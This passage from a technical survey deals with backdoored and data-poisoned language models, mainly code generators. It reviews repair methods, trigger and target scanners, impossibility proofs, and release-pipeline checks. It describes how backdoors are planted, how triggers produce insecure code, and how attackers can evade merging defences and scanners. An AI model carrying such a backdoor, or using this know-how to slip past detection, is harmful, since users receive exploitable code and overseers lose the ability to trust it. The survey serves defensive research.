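In the first stage, the developer invents four meaningless cues and pairs each with a fixed string of random words. Each pair replaces 1% of the training examples. If an attacker has also poisoned the data, the model learns five links, each between an odd cue and an odd answer. Kim and Lee expect it to learn them partly as one general rule. In their tests, the model sometimes mixed up the links, giving the developer's random words in response to the attacker's trigger and the attacker's bad answers in response to the developer's cues.

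The second stage trains that general rule away. The developer takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes a copy of each with each cue added. Let $x$ be a clean instruction and $y$ its proper answer, let $x_d$ be the instruction with a cue, and let $y_d$ be the nonsense that goes with the cue. The loss, averaged over all the copies, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x, y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

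$\mathrm{CE}$ is the ordinary loss, which preserves the model's ability to follow instructions. $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, and $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$. The second part is smallest when the model strongly prefers the proper answer despite the cue. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1.

As printed, the second part of the formula can add at most about 0.07 to the loss, because the ratio cannot be negative. Similar methods use the logarithm of the ratio, which has no such limit, so the printed formula may leave out a logarithm that the program includes.

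In the Llama 2 7B test with a rare-token trigger, attack success fell from 83.5% to 0.9%. Across two models, two kinds of bad answer and four kinds of trigger, final attack success never exceeded 3.7%. The second stage took less than an hour on four A100 processors, after five to eight hours of instruction tuning.

However, the repaired models were worse at following instructions. Qwen3 8B followed 90.4% of test instructions after training on clean data. In the four tests where the attacker wanted rude answers, it followed 78.0% to 84.9% after poisoning and 76.6% to 81.2% after the defence. The poison therefore caused some of the loss, but the defence made it slightly worse in all four tests.

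The number of cues also matters. On Qwen3 1.7B, attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with four cues and between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time with six. For the rare-token trigger, six cues raised the success rate from 7.3% with no defence to 78.9%. Kim and Lee think that too many cues taught the model to respond to anything unusual. A developer using the method on suspect data would not know the attacker's trigger, as Kim and Lee did, and might choose a number of cues that strengthens the attack without realising it.

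Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of the data, far more than the 0.5% that Hossen and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in a code model. The bad answers in Kim and Lee's data were rude replies and unjustified refusals, not insecure code.

### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

MB-Defense can only work on an unknown backdoor if that backdoor has something in common with the ones the developer plants. Kim and Lee measured how the attacker's trigger and the developer's cues changed the activity inside Llama 2 7B, and found the two directions that accounted for most of each change. On average, 25% to 37% of the change from one lay along the other's two main directions, compared with 0.1% or less for random directions. But when the attacker's trigger was a rare token, replacing it with a harmless nonsense token often produced about as much overlap, so some of the similarity may just be the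 model's reaction to an odd word.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. Using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment, they found five components of Qwen3 8B's activity that changed in at least two of three backdoored versions. They then tried suppressing these components in models with other backdoors. One of these backdoors made the model misjudge the tone of a text, and suppressing a single component cut its success by 96%. The best reduction was 42% for a similar backdoor that an attacker had planted by editing the parameters directly. The approach requires a sparse autoencoder made for the specific model.

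Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor could remove others, but not all of them. They trained their Llama model to ignore one known trigger at a time. A backdoor that switched the output to French stopped working when they removed either one that switched it to German or one that changed the text to capitals. Two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly kept working after they removed the other kinds.

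Neither study planted a backdoor that affected code. A backdoor that always inserts the same lines of code is more like the fixed sentences, which were the hardest to remove indirectly, than like a change of language.

### Mixing in clean parameters

The remaining methods can be used on a model after someone else has trained it. Fine-mixing, from 2022, starts with the suspect model and a clean model of the same design. It keeps a random half of the suspect model's parameters, takes the rest from the clean model, and fine-tunes the mixture on clean examples. In Kim and Lee's tests on Llama 2 7B, fine-mixing cut the success rate of rude-answer attacks to between 0.5% and 80.3% and left that of refusal attacks between 27.5% and 83.0%, depending on the trigger. It did better on Qwen3 8B, where it cut the success rate of three of the four rude-answer attacks to 2.3% or less and kept more of the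 model's accuracy than MB-Defense did.

A newer method from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, makes its own clean model. The developer takes the original pretrained model and trains a small adapter on about 10% of the tuning data, which must be clean. The result is then merged with the suspect model. In the simplest version, each merged parameter is a weighted average,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}$$

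while the version the team normally used follows a curve between the two models instead of a straight line. Whatever both models have learned survives the averaging. A backdoor exists in only one of them, so averaging weakens it, often enough to stop it working. The same thing happens to anything useful that only the suspect model has learned.

Lethe also dilutes the prompt by adding dictionary definitions of important words in the user's request, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. In one test on Llama 2, this alone reduced attack success only from 100% to 98.2%, whereas merging alone reduced it to 12.9% and the two together to 3.1%.

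Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on code generation. Their backdoor made a model add a harmless line that prints a message, and they measured attack success on HumanEval. On the original Llama 7B, Lethe cut the success rate from 43% to 0%, while fine-tuning on clean data left it at 42%. On Llama 2, Lethe cut it from 29% to 4%, compared with 17% after fine-tuning. The models solved only 7% to 13% of the problems before the repair, and Lethe lowered that by at most 1.2 percentage points. The test is therefore weak evidence of how much coding ability a more capable model would lose.

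An attacker who knows about the merging can subtract a clean model from the backdoored one in advance. Lethe left the attack success rate at 9% to 15% against this tactic in a test on classifying emotions. Lethe did no measurable harm to models without a backdoor, which matters to a company that only suspects a backdoor.

### Unlearning and pruning

Unlearning means training a model to lose something it has learned. This is fairly easy if the defender knows the trigger. Bouger and colleagues needed only 20 training steps in which normal text followed the trigger. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. They train the suspect model on harmless science questions and then make it unlearn them, expecting the backdoor to disappear too.

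For the unlearning, they record the model's average internal representation of each science question, $h_0$, and then train the current representation, $h$, to point the opposite way by adding

$$1 - \cos(h, -h_0)$$

to the ordinary loss on general questions. This extra term is 2 at the start and 0 once the representation has turned right around. Attack success fell from between 93% and 99% to 1% or less on three models. Simply training the model to get the science questions wrong also removed the backdoors, but did more damage to its ability to predict ordinary text.

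In the same tests, fine-mixing left attack success at 27% to 35%. A method that plants artificial triggers and then unlearns them, much like MB-Defense, left it at 13% to 27%. For an earlier merging method by five of the researchers behind Lethe, the results table gives 36% to 50%, but the text gives about 25%. The sizes of two models also differ between the text and the table, so the paper's exact figures deserve some caution. Each of these teams found its own method did best, and nobody has compared all the methods on the same poisoned code models.

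Pruning switches off some of a model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Older methods switch off neurons that are inactive on clean requests, on the theory that only the backdoor uses them. In Chen and colleagues' code test, this kind of pruning followed by fine-tuning left attack success at 35% on the original Llama, and the model could no longer solve any HumanEval problems.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a more selective method, DeCNIP, in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. It searches for words that act like triggers by making a harmful request look harmless inside the model, finds the neurons that respond to them, and switches off about 0.1% of all neurons. They report that this cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and preserved 97% of ordinary performance on tests that included HumanEval. The backdoors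 they tested made models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. A request for a login page is already harmless, so the search would need a different target to find a backdoor that produces insecure code.

| Method | What the developer must have | Reported cost | Tested on backdoors in code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | Control of the training | Sometimes lower quality on ordinary tasks | Yes, including SQL injection flaws |
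| MB-Defense | Control of the tuning and 128 clean examples | Under an hour of extra training, and some accuracy | No |
| Fine-mixing | A clean model of the same design and some clean examples | A round of fine-tuning | Not in the tests described here |
| Lethe | The suspect model's parameters, its pretrained base and about 10% of the tuning data, clean | 20 to 35 minutes of training | Yes, with a harmless extra line |
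| BackFlush | The parameters and ordinary question-and-answer data, plus a clean model to check for a backdoor first | Two further rounds of training | No |
| DeCNIP | The parameters, with harmful and harmless prompts | About 3% of ordinary performance | No, only for ordinary coding ability |

A company that uses a model through another company's service cannot change its parameters, so it cannot meet most of these requirements. A company that downloads an open-weight model can change them, but it often lacks the original tuning data and so may have to collect its own clean examples. Both mixing methods also need a clean starting point. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the pretrained base also contains the backdoor, and merging would put it back.

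### When the bad behaviour is insecure code

Of these methods, only DeCE was tested on poisoned answers that contained a real vulnerability, and that attack still relied on a trigger. None of the tests used poisoning that, without a trigger, makes a model somewhat more likely to choose a weak key or leave out a login check. Such poisoning may leave no odd cue to unlearn and no neurons that only the attack uses.

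Security tuning such as SafeCoder seems better suited to that problem, because it works the same way whether or not an attacker planted the flaw. But it improved most models only on the types of flaw in its training set, so the developer would have to guess which types the attacker chose.

It is also difficult to check whether a repair has worked. Every success rate in these studies comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, so they could test the repaired model with the right trigger. A company that repairs a downloaded model can measure how much ordinary ability the model has lost, but it cannot test whether the backdoor is gone unless it first finds the trigger.

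## Can a finished model be checked for hidden behaviour?

A company without the training data has to look for signs of poisoning in the model itself. Ordinary malware scanning can search a model file for a hidden program that runs when someone loads the file, but it doesn't look for poisoning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that a backdoor needs no such program, since it is only learned behaviour.

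There are too many possible triggers to try one by one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{18}$ sequences of just four tokens. Researchers have therefore looked for side effects of backdoor training that are easier to find. Which side effects they can check for depends on whether they can only send the model prompts, also have its parameters, or have both its parameters and the model it was tuned from.

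### Looking for the bad answer instead of the trigger

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the text that the attacker wants the model to write, called the target. A model that learns to write the target after the trigger also learns to continue the target from its opening words.

The formula for the share of poisoned examples, $m_c/(m_c+n_c)$, helps explain why this works without the trigger. Let $c$ be the set of answers that begin with the first few words of the target. If the target is an unusual sentence, clean answers rarely begin that way, so nearly all the answers in $c$ are poisoned even when only 1% of the training set is.

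BAIT takes 20 harmless prompts and makes the same token the first word of the answer to each. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all 20 prompts, adds the most likely token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Then it starts again with another first token, until it has tried the whole vocabulary. In a clean model, a question about cooking and a question about national parks soon need different words, so no single continuation stays likely for both. In a backdoored model, the right first token leads to the same sentence every time. The score of a sequence $a_1, \dots, a_m$ is its average probability per token,

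$$Q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \bar P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

where $\bar P$ is the average over the prompts $x$. BAIT flags the model if the best sequence scores above 0.9.

Twenty prompts give only a rough average. In one test, the correct second token had an average probability of 0.17 over 20 prompts, but about 0.68 over several hundred. Therefore, when several tokens have similar average probabilities, BAIT looks one step ahead from each of the top five before choosing one.

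BAIT needs the model's token probabilities as well as its answers, and some services supply a few of these. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the exact target of two. The team tested 153 models in total. In the main comparison, BAIT scored a poisoned model higher than a clean one about 98% of the time, compared with about 61% for older methods that search for the trigger.

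BAIT relies on the backdoor's target output being nearly the same each time. That suits a backdoor that always produces one sentence, but a model can write the same security flaw in many ways.

### Looking for a recurring flaw in code

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that BAIT does poorly on code models. A poisoned model may use different variable and file names each time it writes the flaw, so no exact sequence of tokens stands out. A clean model may set off a false alarm by writing the same harmless code, such as a list of the months, after many prompts. BAIT recovered the target in only 36 of 84 poisoned models (42.9%), even when the researchers gave it the first token of the correct target, which it normally has to find by itself.

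The team's own scanner, CodeScan, compares the structure of the code instead of its exact wording. It needs only the model's answers, and works as follows:

1. The checker chooses a class of vulnerability, such as cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that an attacker has supplied. The checker also collects 20 clean, unfinished programs that could go wrong in this way at the next step.
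2. CodeScan adds one token to the end of each program and has the model continue. It does this for every token in a vocabulary, so each token produces 20 pieces of code.
3. It turns each line into a syntax tree, which represents the line's grammatical structure, and replaces names, constants and arguments with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in a file name now look the same.
4. It groups the 20 pieces by structure, line by line. If one structure clearly outnumbers the others, CodeScan keeps it. If the pieces are too varied, it moves on to the next token.
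5. It puts the most common arguments back into the structure, since a single argument can make a line unsafe. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then judges whether the code contains the chosen vulnerability. If it does, CodeScan flags the model.

Step 4 sometimes produces no clear winner. CodeScan then calculates the entropy of the group sizes, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of the pieces in group $i$. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size. If it is well below that maximum, CodeScan continues with the two largest groups.

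Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of the 111 with about 7 billion parameters, 84 were poisoned and 27 were clean. Half of the 84 had been poisoned without a trigger, a case most other scanners cannot handle. Besides cross-site scripting, the planted flaws included not checking a website's security certificate and making a program reachable from every network the computer is on.

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though judging by the published precision figures, it flagged about three of them for the wrong piece of code. Its average F1 score, near 0.98, reflects those errors but leaves out the clean models. CodeScan also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, an average false alarm rate of 7.41%. With so few clean models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 24%. A scan for one class of vulnerability took 58 minutes on average.

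Much of this success seems to come from the language model that judges the code. When the team skipped the syntax trees and had GPT-5 mini read every batch of code, the F1 scores were between 0.91 and 0.98, but scans took three times as long. The team gave this version some help when a scan ran out of time. GPT-5 mini also recognised about 95% of 300 vulnerable samples disguised with the CodeBreaker attack's methods, whereas GPT-4 recognised between 12% and 36%. Every sample was vulnerable, so this test does not measure how often GPT-5 mini would wrongly flag safe code. The team attributes most of CodeScan's remaining errors to the judge, which sometimes mistook incomplete or harmless code for a vulnerability.

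CodeScan looks only for vulnerabilities its user specifies, so it will miss any others. The team tested it on models completing unfinished Python programs, and it may work differently when a model writes a whole program from a plain-language request. It would probably also miss a poisoned model that leaves out necessary code, such as a login check, because there would be no insecure line to recover.

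### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

A checker with the model file can also examine what happens inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses this access to search for the trigger itself. The scanner relies on memorisation, the tendency of language models to repeat parts of their training data. The backdoored models in the study repeated poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones.

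The scanner gives the model the markers that normally come before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates text that often resembles its tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, then searches the results for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

Next, it puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects that triggers tend to have. One involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the user's prompt drew very little on the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The trigger also made the output more predictable, and made the model's normal answer unlikely. The scanner combines these effects into one score for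 each fragment $x$:

$$L(x) = \gamma A(x) + \delta H(x) + \zeta D(x)$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the fragment, $H$ measures how unpredictable the output is, and $D$ is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the fragment. The team chose the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$. A trigger should make all three terms small, so the scanner keeps the ten fragments with the lowest scores.

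Finally, it tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it checks whether the answers to different questions become similar. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL to check whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. The scanner does not always need the exact trigger, because many of the backdoored models also responded to part of it.

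The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that trigger a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The evidence is weaker for backdoors that trigger insecure code, since only six models had them. The scanner flagged five of the six and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment that was unlike the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. These backdoors are harder to detect this way because the insecure code still has to do what the user asked, so the trigger changes the model's attention and the predictability of its output less.

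Bullwinkel and colleagues' method needs some knowledge of the bad behaviour, although they write that it assumes none. They used different weights for the two kinds of backdoor, and the last step needs a test that suits the behaviour.

The poisoning was also very heavy, covering half of the training examples, or about 1,300 for the fixed reply and 3,500 for insecure code. Hossen and colleagues planted a working code backdoor with 81 poisoned examples, and a model has much less chance to memorise so few.

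*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, September 2026) gives some reason to doubt the scanner. When the researchers had their own backdoored model write freely in much the same way, only one of 512 outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. About 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, and their triggers were themes or attitudes, not fixed strings. Either difference might explain the result. The test shows that a backdoored model won't always repeat its poisoned examples, but one model is not enough to refute the scanner.

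### Comparing the suspect with an imitation

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues propose does not depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a larger collection of prompts and score each prompt $x$ by how far apart the two are, adding up the distance over all layers $l$:

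$$s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert$$

The highest-scoring prompts suggest a subject to investigate even if none of them contains the trigger, because prompts on related subjects also score higher than usual. The team tested the method on 518 groups of prompts written without knowledge of the backdoors. For each backdoored model, the method ranked the relevant groups well above chance, though usually mixed with irrelevant ones. It also ranked politically censored subjects above chance in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in which nobody had planted a backdoor for the test. The method might therefore help investigate reports like the one about DeepSeek-R1 and political terms, although the team did not test whether it can detect insecure code.

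### A test on 800 models

Most of these methods did well on models that their inventors had poisoned. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a common test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, and others made it label dangerous messages as safe or write negatively about a subject. The checker has the model's parameters and knows which kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy for comparison.

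No method reliably found every backdoor. Three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, much like jailbreaks for ordinary models.

A much simpler method worked whenever the backdoor was effective. It tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The team had included the planted trigger among the candidates, so the test shows only that a checker can recognise a trigger when trying it, which is much easier than finding one. A real checker could try every individual token but not every phrase.

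Hughes and colleagues also found that some poisoned models had become easy to jailbreak in general, which is a useful warning sign even if nobody finds the trigger. None of the backdoors involved code.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to reconstruct the triggers for bad behaviour they already knew about. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

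### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Many open-weight models are tuned versions of another public model. Anyone with both models can subtract the original's parameters from the tuned version's to see exactly how tuning changed each parameter.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) shows that part of the trigger can be found from the weight difference alone, without running the suspect model. If tuning has taught a model to react to a certain token, the early-layer parameters that process it should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. Khilar calculates a raw score $s_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary.

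The raw scores are nearly useless, because they mostly reflect the original model. Two clean models tuned from the same base gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the same scores for several clean tuned models, at least five, and uses their average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to find tokens with an unusual score in the suspect:

$$z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

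For all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, the token with the highest $z_t$ was part of the trigger, once punctuation and short fragments were removed. The vocabularies have around 50,000 tokens, so luck cannot explain this. But the two models in that test had only about 360 million parameters each, and the task was artificial. Khilar cites other work in which a different method of classifying models by their parameters worked perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but much less well at 7 billion.

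A scan can also find this trace without finding the part of the model that causes the behaviour. When Khilar restored every parameter used in the scan to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Similarly, in *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that some internal components of models with known triggers identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour.

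*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, looking more for the hidden behaviour than for its trigger. The best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer, then multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates how a change in that layer affects the model's final output. This gives a ranked list of words. For a model secretly trained to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top.

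A word that described the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which word to look for, but someone checking a real model would have to notice it among many lists of words. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, a favourite topic and obedience to harmful requests, but not insecure code.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were false. For example, one method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control model without a backdoor. It had detected that the model had learned to recognise an unusual phrase, which a clean model may also do if its training data includes a company's product names.

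Like the repair methods that mix in clean parameters, these comparisons need a clean original model, because subtraction cancels out any poison that both models contain. Some of the detectors described here fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

### What mathematics says about undetectable backdoors

A better scanner will not necessarily solve the problem. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect, even with full access to the parameters. Let $D$ be any test that takes a model's parameters, runs in a feasible amount of time, and outputs 1 if it considers the model backdoored. Undetectable then means that

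$$\bigl|\,P(D(\text{backdoored}) = 1) - P(D(\text{clean}) = 1)\,\bigr| \le \operatorname{negl}(n)$$

where $\operatorname{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that becomes vanishingly small as the size of the problem, $n$, grows. In other words, every feasible test flags clean models almost exactly as often as backdoored ones.

According to Khilar's summary of the assumptions, the proof covers two kinds of small two-layer network in which part of the network consists of random numbers. Roughly, the attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. To find the pattern, a checker would have to solve one of two mathematical problems, continuous learning with errors or sparse principal component analysis, which researchers believe are infeasible at large sizes. Modern encryption depends on assumptions of the same general kind. Later work has extended such results to pretrained image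 models and, for one class of networks, to checkers with unlimited computing power.

All the results Khilar describes assume an attacker who constructs the parameters directly. Someone who can only add examples to a training set has less control, because ordinary training must be able to learn the backdoor from those examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a checker with the parameters can in principle reconstruct any trigger that ordinary training can learn to recognise, and that poisoned data cannot plant a trigger that is too hard to learn.

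The proof is therefore most relevant to the case of a dishonest developer, who controls the parameters completely. It does not show that poisoned instruction data can create an undetectable backdoor in a code model. Kaneko's argument doesn't provide a working scanner either, since a method can exist in principle and still be impractical.

### What a clean scan tells a buyer

How much a buyer should rely on a scan depends on how common poisoned models are, which nobody knows. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 models are poisoned, and that a scanner catches all 5 but also flags 7.41% of clean models, as CodeScan did on average. The scanner would flag about 74 of the 995 clean models, so only 5 of the 79 flagged models, or about 6%, would be poisoned.

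Checking for more kinds of flaw makes a clean model more likely to be flagged. The 7.41% false-alarm rate is an average for scans that each look for one class of vulnerability. If a buyer checks for ten classes, and the false alarms are independent, more than half of all clean models will fail at least one scan.

False alarms are manageable if the buyer can check them easily. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues reports a suspected trigger, which the buyer can try on new prompts to see whether the model writes more vulnerable code. CodeScan reports the suspicious code, which a security engineer can read. Even if a confirmed problem is an accident of training, it gives the buyer a good reason to avoid the model.

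When a model passes, the buyer wants to know how likely it is to be poisoned anyway. If $\pi$ is the share of models that are poisoned, $r$ the share of those that the scanner catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

In the example, this probability was 0.5% before the scan. Afterwards it depends on how well the scanner detects the kind of attack that the buyer is worried about:

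| Share of poisoned models the scanner catches | Poisoned models that pass | Clean models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 921 | 0% |
| 80% | 1 | 921 | 0.11% |
| 7.41%, the same as for clean models | 4.6 | 921 | 0.5% |

The last row describes an attack that the scanner can't recognise. The scanner flags these poisoned models only as often as clean ones, so passing the scan doesn't change the probability that a model is poisoned. This could easily happen with code models. BAIT would probably miss a flaw that the model writes differently each time, and CodeScan would probably miss one that was not on its list. A general increase in ordinary mistakes, like the one CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, has no fixed text for either scanner to recover.

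A seller's statement that a model "passed a backdoor scan" means little by itself. The buyer needs to know which vulnerabilities and kinds of trigger the scan covered, how often the scanner detected them in models of similar size, and how heavily those models were poisoned. The result also applies only to the exact version scanned. A buyer can confirm the version of a downloaded file by comparing its fingerprint with that of the scanned file, but the provider of an online service can replace the model at any time.

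## What can a product do when it cannot inspect the model?

A company that rents a model cannot scan its parameters, and a downloaded model that passes a scan may still have a backdoor. In both cases, the company can check what the model writes and limit what its agents can do, much as it would with code from a stranger. These checks work the same way whether a flaw comes from an attacker or from an ordinary mistake.

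### One change on its way to release

Suppose a team at an online shop asks an agent to add a page where customers can download their invoices. The agent writes the page, adds a package that makes PDF files and runs the project's tests. The new page might put the invoice number from the web address straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. It might not check that the invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it. The package might be malicious, or an extra line of code might send customer data to an outside server.

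Static analysis usually comes first because it is fast. A scanner has a good chance of finding the SQL injection, since it can follow the invoice number from the web address to the database. It will probably not detect that the ownership check is missing, because nothing in the code specifies who may see an invoice. In Improta's tests, Semgrep flagged about 60% of the vulnerable examples and 7% of those without vulnerabilities. Hossen and colleagues note that researchers have also published disguised vulnerabilities that common analysers miss.

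The team might then ask the model to improve its own code, but this can make the code less secure. eu-LISA cites a controlled experiment in which the number of vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of such requests, so the team needs to scan the code again after every round. *AI Coding Assistants* (2024), by the French and German cybersecurity agencies ANSSI and BSI, suggests having a chatbot criticise the code. Sun and colleagues found that models could identify about 70% of the flaws they had just written when asked to review them. However, a chatbot that runs on the same model might have the same backdoor, so using a different model is safer.

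The team should check the PDF package before installing it, because some packages run code during installation. Tools such as OWASP Dependency-Check look for packages with known vulnerabilities. For an unfamiliar package, ANSSI and BSI recommend looking at when it first appeared, how many people use it and how active its repository is. This would expose a package that an attacker registered last week under a name that models tend to invent, but not a popular package whose latest version an attacker has just altered. A stricter company allows only packages on an approved list. This blocks invented names unless someone approves one by mistake, but developers have to wait for approval of every new package.

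Next, the team can run the code in isolation, with made-up customer data and no network connection. The extra line then cannot reach the outside server, and a log can record the attempt. A test that logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice would reveal the missing ownership check, but somebody has to think to write it. Ordinary functional tests are a poor substitute, since nearly four in five of the programs that passed them in experiments by Yu and colleagues were still exploitable. Harmful code may also do nothing during the test if its trigger occurs only on the real server.

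Isolation also limits the damage if the package is ransomware, which is why ANSSI and BSI recommend it for the whole development environment. Good measurements of how much harm isolation prevents are hard to find, and the amount would depend on what the isolated code can still access.

Someone who knows the shop is most likely to notice that the page never checks who owns an invoice. But people miss many flaws. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of the participants who had an assistant wrote code open to SQL injection. They were mostly students checking their own work, so an independent professional reviewer should do better. Defra, the UK government's environment department, tells its developers to use a second reviewer for security-critical code.

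Reviewers also have limited time. If agents double the number of changes and the same people review them, each change gets half as much attention. ANSSI and BSI therefore say that companies must expand their quality-assurance teams to match any gain in developers' productivity. They also suggest labelling AI-generated code to help security testers and outside auditors decide where to look.

Limited permissions reduce the harm from whatever gets through. If the invoice page's database account can read only invoices, SQL injection cannot delete orders or reveal passwords, but it can still reveal every customer's invoices. The agent's permissions need limits too. Defra wants a human approval step between a model and anything that writes to a database, runs a command or merges code. People can approve a request without reading it properly, so withholding a permission the agent doesn't need is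 more reliable than asking someone to approve each use.

eu-LISA also describes CaMeL, a protective layer around a model that deals mainly with prompt injection. It works out from the user's request which steps to take and where data may flow, then uses a separate interpreter to enforce security rules on those steps. Text in a file that the agent reads later should then have much less power to add new steps. If the model that plans the steps has a backdoor, the plan itself may be bad, and only the rules would limit the damage.

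How much do several checks achieve together? If check $i$ misses a share $m_i$ of flaws, and the misses are independent, the share that reaches release is

$$m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n$$

Two checks that each miss 60% of flaws let 36% through if their misses are independent, but more if they tend to miss the same flaws. For example, if half of all flaws are invisible to both checks and each independently catches 80% of the rest, each still misses 60% overall, but 52% of flaws get past both. A second scanner of the same type therefore adds less than a reviewer or an exploit test, especially against an attacker who has chosen a flaw that scanners miss.

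### Intervening while the model writes

A product that controls how the model picks each token can also act before the code is finished. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A company cannot patch a flaw built into a chip the way it can patch software after release.

The method relies on a guess about where attackers put triggers. A word such as "8-bit" determines what the chip must do, so if a backdoor depended on it, engineers might notice the change in behaviour during testing. A request for tidy code doesn't affect the tests. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to prefer wording of this harmless-looking sort, and designed the method to reduce its influence:

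1. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters shortens the request to its functional requirements. For example, it reduces a request for "an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" to "4-bit shift register with async reset".
2. The main model calculates a score for every possible next token twice, once from the full request and once from the short one.
3. The program measures how much the two sets of scores differ.
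4. It combines them, giving the full request less weight when the difference is large.

Let $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{short}}$ be the two lists of scores, and let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The difference and the combined scores are

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{short},i})^2}, \qquad \ell = \ell_{\text{short}} + e^{-\beta D}(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{short}})$$

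The usual setting is $\beta = 1.5$. The extra wording in the full request then keeps 86% of its influence if $D$ is 0.1, 22% if $D$ is 1, and 1% if $D$ is 3. An ordinary style request should change the scores slightly, while a trigger should change them a lot.

Yang and colleagues also prove that a trigger cannot shift the scores by more than $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25, however strong it is. The experiments are better evidence than this proof, because the proof assumes that $D$ is about as large as the shift. $D$ averages over the whole vocabulary, so this assumption can fail badly. If a trigger raised the score of just one token by 20 in a vocabulary of 32,000, $D$ would be about 0.11 and the token would keep 85% of its advantage.

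The team tested three code models of about 7 billion parameters with three kinds of trigger, poisoning 5% of the training data. The poisoned models added a hidden circuit that did not affect functional tests. On 156 design tasks, the method cut the average attack success rate from 89% to 2.16%. Having GPT-5 rewrite each request left the rate at 24%. On a second set of 56 tasks, the main results give 1.39% and another table gives 2.57%. The lower figure seems to include results from a stronger setting for one model.

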